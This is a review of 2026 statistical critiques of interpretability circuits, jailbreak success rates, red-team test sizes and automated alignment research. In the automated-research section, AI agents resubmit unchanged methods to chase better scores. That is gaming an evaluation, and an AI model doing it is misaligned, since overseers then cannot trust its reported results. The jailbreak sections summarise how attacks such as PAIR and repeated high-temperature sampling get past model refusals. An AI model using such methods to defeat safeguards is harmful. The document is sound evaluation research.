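Exact scores need a separate run for every edge and prompt, so researchers usually approximate them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's value by the slope of the output with respect to that value. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the slope over several points between the two prompts. ACDC, a slower method, tests edges one by one and removes those whose absence hardly changes the output.

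Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was typically about half the mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Because only the top edges are kept, small errors in the average scores can change which edges are in the circuit. Suppose two edges near the cutoff have true scores that differ by 5%, and each score has a standard deviation equal to its mean. If their errors are independent, the weaker edge will score higher in about 36% of samples of 100 prompts and about 13% of samples of 1,000.

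### What happens when the prompts change

Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on three small language models and three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement, and completing a range of years with a later year. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and repeated the whole discovery procedure on each. They also tried new prompts from the same generator and paraphrases of the original prompts. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two equal-sized circuits with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges.

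| What changed | Mean overlap (Jaccard) | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share 89% of their edges.

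The three rows are hard to compare. The paraphrasing figures leave out subject-verb agreement, a task on which the output of one model's circuits differed from the model's own about three quarters of the time. The gap between the first two rows is also odd, because bootstrap samples and fresh samples of the same size should shift the averages by about the same amount. Méloux and colleagues infer that circuits are more robust to new prompts than to sampling noise, but a difference in the size or makeup of the datasets could explain the gap equally well.

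The overlap was much lower when they kept the prompts and changed the settings. For one model, they compared the circuits from seven configurations with a typical circuit for each task, and the overlap fell as low as 0.07 for IOI and 0.09 for years. These circuits were tiny. The 0.07 comes from circuits of nine and six edges that share one edge (1/14). The 0.09 comes from circuits of ten and 28 edges, which could not have scored above 0.36 even if the larger had contained all of the smaller. The IOI circuits also disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts. The low overlaps are therefore better evidence about small, inaccurate circuits than about circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour.

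### Which variation can be reduced

More prompts help. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which finds circuits in image models, reports that their stability rose steadily with the number of samples.

Better scoring can also make circuits vary less. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that EAP-IG multiplies an edge's total change by its average slope, even if the change and the slope occur at different points between the two prompts. Suppose an edge's value rises from 0 to 1 entirely in the second half of the path, while the output responds to it with a slope of 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 1, although its change never affected the output. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the slope at each step by the change in that step and adds up the results, so it scores this edge 0. They took four separate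 samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. In general, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, sometimes more, and reproduced the behaviour about equally well.

Some variation remains because the model handles differently worded prompts in different ways. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each individual prompt in the agreement task, and these circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. A circuit averaged over several templates therefore depends on the mix of templates, and testing thousands more prompts from the same templates provides little evidence about a new one. The number of templates limits how far the result generalizes, much as the number of scenarios did for 200 transcripts from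 20 scenarios.

How much the remaining variation matters depends on what the circuit is for. *CircuitSteer* (2026) used circuits of SAE features to build vectors that steer a model away from unwanted behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two random draws of examples gave sycophancy circuits with an edge overlap of only 0.58, but the steering vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. The vectors average over many features, so swapping a few edges hardly changes them. Two draws are very few, but the result suggests that a circuit can be stable enough for steering even when it is too unstable to read as an explanation.

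The meaning of a high stability figure also depends on what varied between runs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) responds to Méloux and colleagues and reports a mean overlap of 0.973 between runs on image models, over 40 seeds and 100 image classes. Each run combines results from 1,000 random deletion masks, which averages out much of the randomness between seeds. As with repeated cross-validation, this makes the result for one data set more repeatable, but circuits found on separate sets of images could overlap less.

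### Random networks as a baseline

A stable explanation can still be spurious. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had tested many locations without correcting for multiple comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results from AI research. Probes, SAEs and circuit methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks that had learned nothing because their weights were random.

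They propose a test in which an explanation has to fit the trained model better than the same method's explanations fit random networks. The researcher randomises the weights B times, applies the method to each network, and measures how well each explanation fits, for instance by a probe's accuracy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that fit at least as well)/(B + 1)

One experiment used probes on BERT, an early language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 versions of BERT with random weights. A random network still turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn which words are common in bad reviews. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. In a third experiment, probes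 had to predict the coordinates of places, and the final layers of a small Pythia model beat random networks.

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer is significant only if it outperforms all 20. The test is therefore too weak to show that BERT's later layers contain no information about sentiment, and their lead over the random networks was growing. No layer could remain significant after correction for testing all 12 layers. Holm's method would require at least 239 random networks for that.

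The choice of null model determines what a significant result means. Shuffled labels test whether the activations contain any information about the label, and random weights test whether training added any of that information. For a circuit, random sets of edges of the same size test whether the discovery method selected edges better than chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues call beating a random network a very low bar. They attribute the field's unstable results mainly to non-identifiability, meaning that several explanations fit the same evidence equally well. If a model has two redundant routes to an answer, a circuit containing either one can reproduce the behaviour, and testing more prompts cannot establish which is "the" circuit.

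### 15,840 ways to analyse one behaviour

The EU's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk AI systems reach their decisions. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts who used circuits for this purpose would file the same statement. He studied GPT-2 small on IOI and took every setting from published software. Each analysis variant combined one of seven ways to score edges with a way to remove edges, a way to corrupt the prompts, a measure of success, a threshold, a prompt wording, and a random sample of prompts.

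Mahale registered his plan and decision rules before the main run. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 variants. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, so the results describe the other 7,561. Just over half of those used the same measure of success. A fixed program described each circuit, stating whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed.

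Two variants chosen at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. This flip rate would be 88.9% with nine equally common statements. The most common statement, from 41% of variants, placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common, from 28%, placed it in late layers. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 0.04. The 95% interval for the flip rate is narrow, from 72.5% to 73.8%, but it covers only variation within this grid, not other models or tasks.

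Agreeing on a single choice did not solve the problem. The flip rate was still 59.4% with the measure of success fixed, and fixing any other choice lowered it by about three points at most. Fixing the prompt sample lowered it by only 0.1 points, but sampling may still matter, because two variants with the same prompts still differ in other settings, and those differences are usually enough to change the statement.

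Circuit size mattered most. The circuits had from ten to 10,000 edges, depending on where the threshold rule cut them off. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and removed size from the statement, the flip rate was 27.1%, still above the 20% limit he had set in advance. He also drew random circuits of the same sizes. The table gives flip rates for statements that include both layers and size.

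| Edges | Discovered circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, discovered circuits had a lower flip rate than random ones (27.5% versus 42.3%). With all sizes pooled, the random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7%, and the discovered circuits appeared less consistent than random ones. Mahale warns against relying on the pooled comparison because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every head and block in the model, so it always leads to the same statement.

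This second comparison also combines circuit sizes that gave very different results. Ten-edge circuits account for just over half of all same-size pairs and largely determine the result. Discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones at every size up to 200 edges and less consistent from 500 to 2,000. Circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 edges cover so much of the model that the resulting statement never changed. Excluding these large circuits raises the same-size flip rate for discovered circuits from 27.5% to about 45%. Consistency is also a poor way to compare a method with chance, because a method that always gives the same useless answer is perfectly consistent.

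An analyst could report the variation instead of choosing one variant. *CIRCUS* (2026) proposes counting how often each edge appears across many settings and classifying edges as core, contingent or noise. The counts depend on which settings the analyst includes, so a core edge may not appear in every reasonable analysis.

### Whether different circuits do the same work

If a model has redundant routes, two circuits with few edges in common might carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then other words, then A B C again, and has to produce D. They divided words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they ran ACDC on three fresh samples of prompts in each of five Pythia models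 with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

The average overlap was at most about 0.79 in the smallest model and 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from the same band overlapped only 0.013 to 0.032 more than circuits from different bands. To see whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added edges that ACDC had found for only one band. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and 73.3 points on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over, compared with 81% in the smallest model. In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy.

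A transfer test is informative only if it can fail, so Makou and colleagues trained small networks in which the first token determined whether to copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. A separate experiment confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts in six networks, and in those networks the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is a useful control, although a network built to have two mechanisms may be an easier case than a large language model.

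They also found that how a circuit is tested can hide its gaps. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected head or block, not only the selected edges. Keeping them all raised accuracy by 22 to 85 points for the edges common to all conditions, so two circuit methods scored in these different ways are not comparable.

Mahale argues that his circuits are not interchangeable in this sense. If they were, he reasons, they would succeed on the same prompts, but Cohen's kappa for their successes was only 0.015, barely above chance. A low kappa is weaker evidence against a single mechanism than it seems, however, because circuits that rarely fail can fail on different prompts for minor reasons. Two circuits that are each right with probability a, and make independent mistakes, agree on a² + (1 − a)² of prompts. In Makou and colleagues' four larger models, average accuracy was 88%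 to 96%, which implies agreement of 79% to 92%. They report 78% to 93%, so kappa may be close to zero for their circuits as well, even though the transfer test suggests one mechanism.

Kappa is no more informative for Mahale's smallest circuits, which were right on only about 51% of prompts. If "right" means preferring the correct name of the two, that is roughly chance, and answers at chance are uncorrelated whatever the mechanism. Makou and colleagues' results suggest why such circuits are common. When they limited EAP-IG to as many edges as ACDC had kept, its circuits were right on only 2% to 15% of prompts in the four larger models. Mahale used the same family of gradient methods, so many of his circuits may be parts of a mechanism rather than alternative mechanisms.

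The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Makou and colleagues changed the prompts and compared circuits that worked, while Mahale changed the method and included many circuits that worked badly. Both results mean that the edges of a single circuit are weak evidence of where a model carries out a computation. A direct test would be to take Mahale's variants, keep the circuits that reproduce the behaviour with fewer than 5,000 edges, and check whether their edges can replace each other. Mahale has preregistered a replication on Pythia-160M, one of the models in the copying study.

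### Testing a particular circuit

Even if a circuit is not unique, a team can test what it does. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn the idea of a perfect circuit into three testable requirements:

- **Preservation:** the circuit performs as well as the whole model.
- **Localisation:** without the circuit, the model can no longer do the task.
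- **Minimality:** the circuit has no redundant edges.

Of the circuits from earlier research, the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns, passed two of these tests. Another, which completes code documentation, passed the minimality test. Passing all three is hard when, for example, a model has two redundant routes. A circuit with one route can pass the first and third tests but fails the second because the other route still works. A circuit with both routes contains redundant edges, so it fails the minimality test.

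Like any test for exact equality, a strict test can pass a poor circuit when it uses 20 prompts and fail a very good one when it uses 20,000. Shi and colleagues also offer more flexible tests, which measure how close a circuit comes to the ideal. All their tests take the circuit as given, as Méloux and colleagues note, so a pass does not mean that repeating the search with new prompts would find the same circuit.

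### Looking at the results before the end

Researchers often watch such a test as it runs and stop when the result looks clear, which raises the false positive rate. A team that runs an ordinary test at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches will falsely find a difference between equal methods about 19% of the time.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, applies a remedy called a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every prompt. The probability that any of these intervals ever misses the true value is at most 5%, so the team can look as often as it likes and stop at any time. The simplest version, for scores between 0 and 1, divides the allowed error δ (here 0.05) among all possible sample sizes n:

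average ± √(log(2/δₙ)/(2n)), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

The δₙ add up to δ, which gives the guarantee but widens the interval. After 200 prompts the interval extends 19 points to either side, and after 2,000 it still extends 7.

A second version of the interval is much narrower when scores vary little. It uses a hypothetical gambler for each candidate value m of the true average. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it by 1 + λ(score − m) after each prompt, where the bet λ may depend only on earlier scores. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The interval therefore excludes every m for which the gambler reaches 20 units.

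Suppose a circuit gets a perfect score of 1 on every prompt, and the team wants to show its true average is above 0.9. Asiaee limits λ to 0.5, so each prompt multiplies the money by at most 1.05, and it takes 62 prompts to reach 20. An exact test with a sample size fixed in advance would need 29. His limit on λ causes the difference. With a λ of 1/0.9, the gambler would also reach 20 after 29 perfect scores, but a single score of 0 would wipe out the money.

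Asiaee tested both versions on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. He measured how much of the correct behaviour returned when he restored a circuit's heads in a corrupted prompt. A 13-head circuit recovered 97.2% on average. The betting method needed 102 prompts to establish that the true average was at least 90%, and the simple method needed 1,875. In a separate check with 500 runs per setting, he looked after every ten samples and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The intervals still contained the true value at least as often as the stated confidence level.

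To compare two circuits, Asiaee recommends applying the method to paired differences. The choice of interval can determine whether the comparison finds a difference. In a test of two ways to simplify a network that reads handwritten digits, the difference was 3.3 points, with a margin of error of 6.7 points for the simple interval and 1.6 points for the betting interval.

A team that picks the best of many circuits also has to correct for the selection. With a Bonferroni correction for 100 circuits, the gambler must reach 2,000 units instead of 20, which takes 156 perfect scores instead of 62. If the team has already chosen its circuit, testing it on fresh prompts is simpler.

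The guarantee covers a circuit's average score on one kind of prompt and intervention, and does not show that the circuit is the model's mechanism. In the GPT-2 experiment, circuits with 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads all passed both the 90% and 95% thresholds. Results also depend on the intervention. One simplified digit network matched the original in 99% of tests when Asiaee swapped each internal value with 10% probability, but in only 69% when he raised the probability to 50%.

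## 2026: comparing attacks, defences and safety scores

An attack success rate is usually the fraction of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds, rather than the fraction of attempts that succeed. Each request may involve one attempt or several hundred, so the rate depends on how many attempts the attacker is allowed, just as a circuit's score depends on the intervention used to test it. Studies published in 2026 examine when such rates can show that one attack, model or training method is better than another.

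### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would not show that the new drug is better, however many patients were enrolled. A team measuring an attack's success rate has to state which population of requests the rate covers, what counts as success, what the attacker may do, and how several attempts combine into one verdict. The measurements also have to be valid, which they are not if, for example, the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

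More attempts alone can greatly increase an attack's measured success rate. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which becomes about 60% over 90 attempts although the attack has not improved.

Real requests differ in how vulnerable they are, which changes the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes this variation with a Beta distribution with parameters α and β and mean α/(α + β). The chance that all k attempts on a random request fail is then the product of (β + i)/(α + β + i) for i from 0 to k − 1. *The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request as a success only if every attempt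 works, which measures how reliable an attack is. The table applies both rules to four cases with the same single-attempt success rate.

| How vulnerability varies between requests | One attempt | At least one of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests equally vulnerable | 5% | 40% | 0.0% |
| Some variation (α = 0.5, β = 9.5) | 5% | 31% | 0.0% |
| Strong variation (α = 0.05, β = 0.95) | 5% | 14% | 0.6% |
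| One request in 20 always works, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Converting a single-attempt rate into a best-of-ten rate therefore requires knowing how vulnerability varies across requests. A team that records every attempt can calculate both rates. If an attack succeeded on 2 of 20 attempts at a request, a random ten of those attempts would include a success 76% of the time. Averaging these probabilities over all requests gives the best-of-ten rate. The sample size is the number of requests, however many attempts the team makes at each one.

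### 392 attempts against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. The new attack had a success rate of 89% and the older one 31%. For each request, the new attack collected eight responses under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words, 392 in all, and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the older attack collected only one response. If all requests were equally vulnerable, an attack with a 0.6% chance of success per response would succeed on 89% of them in 392 attempts. A gap of 58 points would pass a significance test, but it does not show which attack would succeed more often with equal numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the older attack 392 attempts too, using the prompts it produces on the way to its final one.

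They then tested whether the settings or the repetition had produced the high rate. For each of the 49 settings, they collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests. With one response per request, the success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly on others where it had been nearly zero. These changes cancelled out in the average, but small increases matter over repeated attempts, since a request with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 49.

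In a second experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large study of 17 attacks and sent each one to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with no attack applied and at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The original study had reported 88% for its best attack, with about 50 attempts per request, and less than 60% for most of the others. Its no-attack baseline was lower, at 31%, because it allowed only one attempt per request.

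The 83% probably overstates the harm. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as successes, then with 50 independent responses per request it would record at least one success for about 40% of requests, even if the model never complied. Some of the requests were also harmless. Of ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. But the same problems can inflate the published rates for the attacks, so a new attack should still have to beat plain repetition with the same judge and the same number of attempts. Even then, some attacks may use more computation, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out, because they run additional models or long calculations between attempts.

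One reproducible example is enough to show that a model can produce a certain harmful output, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work with only that aim from their argument.

### Reporting every setting

Most attacks have adjustable settings, and papers often report results only for the best combination. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) call for publishing the success rate under every setting tested, along with two summary measures. The variant sensitivity measure is (best rate − mean rate)/best rate. It is zero if all settings work equally well and close to one if only a few work. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds.

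They tested two attacks on 100 requests. PAIR had nine configurations (three templates, each with one, two or three rounds of conversation), and bijection learning had 36 (combinations of two numerical settings).

| Attack | Target model | Best setting | Mean of all settings | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral 7B | 69% | 40% | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3 0.6B | 75% | 52% | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral 7B | 81% | 16% | 100% |
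| Bijection learning | Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7% | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 3% | 43% |

(For PAIR, union coverage is for the three templates with three rounds each.)

Attackers may use the best setting, so Maple and colleagues agree that the best rate is meaningful. They add that an attacker can also try several settings in turn, so a defender who prepares only for the best one will miss some vulnerable requests.

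That is a good reason to publish the full table, but the two summary measures are harder to interpret. Sensitivity depends on which settings the researchers include. On Mistral 7B, six of the 36 bijection settings share one value and succeed on 49% to 81% of requests, while the other 30 average 6%. Sensitivity is 0.80 for the full set and 0.19 for those six. An attacker who had seen the table would not use the other 30, and a researcher could make any attack look fragile by adding settings that fail.

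Union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one template succeeds, rises with the number of attempts. Maple and colleagues conclude that PAIR's templates complement each other by succeeding on different requests. With three rounds on Mistral 7B, the templates had success rates of 53%, 55% and 69%. If their successes were independent, coverage would be 93%, but it was 88%. For both models and every number of rounds, observed coverage is 1 to 5 points below the figure expected under independence. Three runs of the best template might have covered just as many requests, so the researchers would need a control that repeats one template the same number of times to show that the templates find different weaknesses. The study also tests only two attacks and three small open models.

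### When the order of two models reverses

The settings of a benchmark can matter as much as those of an attack. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5) on five benchmarks. It varied the prompt template, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method, which gave 612 combinations of model, benchmark and settings. For each pair of models, the reversal rate is how often the model that won less often came out ahead, so it cannot exceed 50%. The table gives the highest rate among the three pairs, and how many of the six possible rankings of the three models appeared under at least one setting.

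| Benchmark | Subject | Settings | Highest reversal rate | Rankings found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 48 | 48% | 5 of 6 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 48 | 44% | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 48 | 35% | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest | Needless refusals | 48 | 29% | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 12 | 25% | 3 of 6 |

On XSTest, an evaluator could therefore have obtained any ranking of the three models by choosing suitable settings. Some of the reversals come from mixing two scoring methods that measure different things. One scores the model's written answer, and the other compares the probabilities the model gives to fixed options. With written answers only, the highest reversal rate fell to 36% on TruthfulQA and 25% on BBQ, but did not fall on ToxiGen or XSTest. With probabilities only, TruthfulQA had no reversals in 12 settings. When Li and colleagues kept only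 the most standard choices, CrowS-Pairs had no reversals either, but XSTest still produced five of the six possible rankings.

The reversal rate ignores the size of the lead, so a lead of one question counts as much as a lead of 20 points. Each benchmark had at most 295 questions. At that size, one question is worth 0.3 points, and if two models disagree on 30% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so leads below about 6 points are not significant. Two models of nearly equal quality will change places under almost any change of settings. The evidence would be stronger if each model were significantly ahead under some settings, after a correction for the number of settings.

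Li and colleagues also ran all the main tests at reduced numerical precision, as people do to fit a model on a consumer graphics card. When they repeated a small part of the study at higher precision, scores typically changed by 1.7 points, with one change of 20.7 points, and the ranking stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons. They used a single sample of questions for each benchmark, and none involved attacks. The study shows that reversals happen with small models and common settings, but not how often they happen with larger models or in published rankings in general.

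### What a small red-team test can establish

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) accepts such criticisms but rejects the conclusion that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. A modest test can support some claims about a single model, and a team can calculate which ones before running it.

Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a model's failure rate is p or that it is half of p. If the model passes all n independent trials, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of

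((1 − p/2)/(1 − p))ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. With that many prompts, the factor is about 14 when p is 1% but only 1.3 when p is 0.1%. The next table shows how many trials without a failure each claim requires.

| Claim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with failure rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| The odds shift tenfold towards the lower rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
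| The odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

A few hundred prompts are therefore enough to detect failures that occur once in 100 attempts, but far too few to detect rare, catastrophic ones. Comparing two models takes more prompts. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes 3,679 prompts per model, and that a test using AdvBench would detect it only 23% of the time. The calculation treats the two sets of results as independent. Pairing the results by prompt would reduce the number needed, but it would still be more than 1,200 even if the safer model failed only on prompts where the other also failed.

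Kaur's most surprising claim is that a test with no failures can be stronger evidence than a test with one. The arithmetic is right, but the claim is easy to misread. With 520 prompts, a 1% failure rate would produce 5.2 failures on average, and a 0.5% rate would produce 2.6. One failure is fewer than expected at either rate, so it also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than no failures would. As Kaur acknowledges, when a failure rate p is compared with half that rate, a single failure in 520 prompts counts against the model only if p is below about 0.27%.

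The same reasoning applies to red-team campaigns, in which people or programs adapt each attempt to the last. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure against a new model raises the odds that the model is safe ninefold. If it breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, even five failed campaigns raise the odds less than eightfold. Judging what a failed campaign shows therefore requires the success rate against safe models as well as unsafe ones. The rate against safe models is hard to measure because someone has to decide which models are safe. A campaign of 100 adaptive prompts counts as one trial because each prompt depends on the earlier ones.

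Published results do not always make clear whether they count prompts or responses. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model gives four harmful results on 328 prompts, but the model answered each prompt five times. Kaur points out that readers cannot work out the failure rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

Kaur's sample sizes apply to one model, one judge, one kind of prompt and one attempt at a time. With no failures on 520 prompts, the 95% upper limit on the average failure rate is 0.57% per attempt. An attacker with 100 independent attempts at each request could still succeed on up to 44% of requests. If the prompts come in groups of 25 built from the same template, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups, 520 prompts provide only as much information as about 153 independent ones. The objections of Chouldechova and colleagues therefore apply again when someone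 uses a result with no failures to predict what a persistent attacker could do, or to rank two models.

### 1,601 methods against 30 human ideas

The number of attempts also matters in comparisons of safety training, especially now that AI agents can try hundreds of methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, shared their results and tried about 150 methods. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. Three to five benchmarks measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed. A method's score was the geometric mean of these shares, so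 it was zero if the method left even one benchmark unimproved.

The highest of 150 noisy scores is partly due to luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A monitor flagged 39 methods for cheating, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. One of these reruns reached the top three. The effect of luck is probably limited, though. If three benchmarks with 200 items each rise from 50% to 90%, the combined score has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the top score among 150 equally good methods would exceed the true value by at most about 6 points on average.

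For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from the agents, and the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. They then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen one with Petri, a tool in which one language model is used to provoke bad behaviour over a conversation and another to score the result. They did not use Petri scores to select methods, so those scores are free of selection bias. The chosen methods scored better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

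This is good evidence that the training worked, but not that the top-ranked method was the best. Petri scores models from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, the mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the top-ranked method scored 2.1. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each failure, so their results don't establish whether the top half of the ranking matters.

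The check for side effects was weak. A method failed only if its 95% interval on a test of general ability lay entirely below the untrained model's interval, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winners passed, even though their scores for following instructions all fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Such a consistent drop is unlikely to be chance. A paired test on the same prompts would have detected smaller losses.

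Such checks can also decide which method wins. In a separate run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48 points but was rejected because it refused harmless requests more often. The best method that passed scored 21.6, and its refusal score was as high as the rule allowed. When a rule rejects only statistically significant harm, a long search can end with a method whose harm is just short of significant.

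The human comparison was much less even. Twenty-eight safety researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. They never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. But each failure had only about four human ideas, against 150 from the agents. If every method, human or agent, were equally likely to score highest, the agents would still win on all seven failures more than 80% of the time. The seven wins are therefore almost no evidence that the agents had better ideas. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison, because the humans could not iterate.

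The agents' lead over the humans depends on which human score is used. In a chart in Anthropic's public summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and the humans closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the best method from several runs, while the humans' figure averages all their proposals. According to the summary's text, the best agent method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that the best human proposal closed roughly 60% to 70% of the gap.

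For a fairer comparison, Chen and colleagues ran the same search 30 times from a human idea and 30 times from whatever the agents chose. The two groups reached similar scores. This suggests that the agents won more through repeated trials with feedback than through better starting ideas, but it is not conclusive because the agents were free to abandon the human idea.

In an earlier experiment by Anthropic, the task was to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. A score of 1 meant matching a model trained on correct labels. The human baseline came from two researchers who had spent seven days refining their methods. The agents scored 0.97 on the data they had worked with. The Decoder reports that on new tasks, their best method scored 0.94 for mathematics but only 0.47 for code.

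## 2026: an audit of published tests and a new test for cross-validation

A comparison that gives two methods the same number of attempts and the same tuning can still fail if the team analyzes the results with a statistical test that assumes independent data. Dietterich showed in 1998 that cross-validation breaks this assumption. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) counted how often researchers still make this mistake, measured its effect in simulations, and proposed a new test that avoids it.

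### From 2,400 papers to 210

Zeng and colleagues searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for papers from June 2020 to June 2025 that used cross-validation and compared methods. They included only journals with an impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) of at least 15, because such journals usually have the strictest statistical review.

| Papers that | Number |
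|---|---|
| Matched the search | 2,400 |
| Compared the predictive performance of two or more models | 1,875 |
| Clearly reported a p-value or confidence interval for the comparison | 867 |
| Clearly calculated it from the results of cross-validation folds | 265 |
| Named a test that the auditors could classify | 210 |

The last step removed 54 papers that gave only confidence intervals and one whose test was invalid for an unrelated reason. Claude Opus 4.1, a language model, did the first reading. In a check of 50 papers, it had wrongly passed ten at the third step, so people reread all 1,197 papers it had passed at that step.

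Of the 210 papers, 204 (97%; 95% Wilson interval 94% to 99%) used a test that is invalid because it treats the folds as independent, most often the paired t-test or a Wilcoxon test. Four of the other six used the corrected resampled t-test.

That share applies only to papers that clearly tested results from folds. The 204 papers are 24% of those that reported a p-value or interval and 11% of those that compared models. The remaining papers may also be unsound, since 54% of all the comparisons came with no clear test or interval, and many others described their procedure too vaguely to judge. Zeng and colleagues stress that a finding backed by an invalid test may still be true, because a large enough difference would pass a valid test too. They cite three of their own earlier papers among those that made the mistake.

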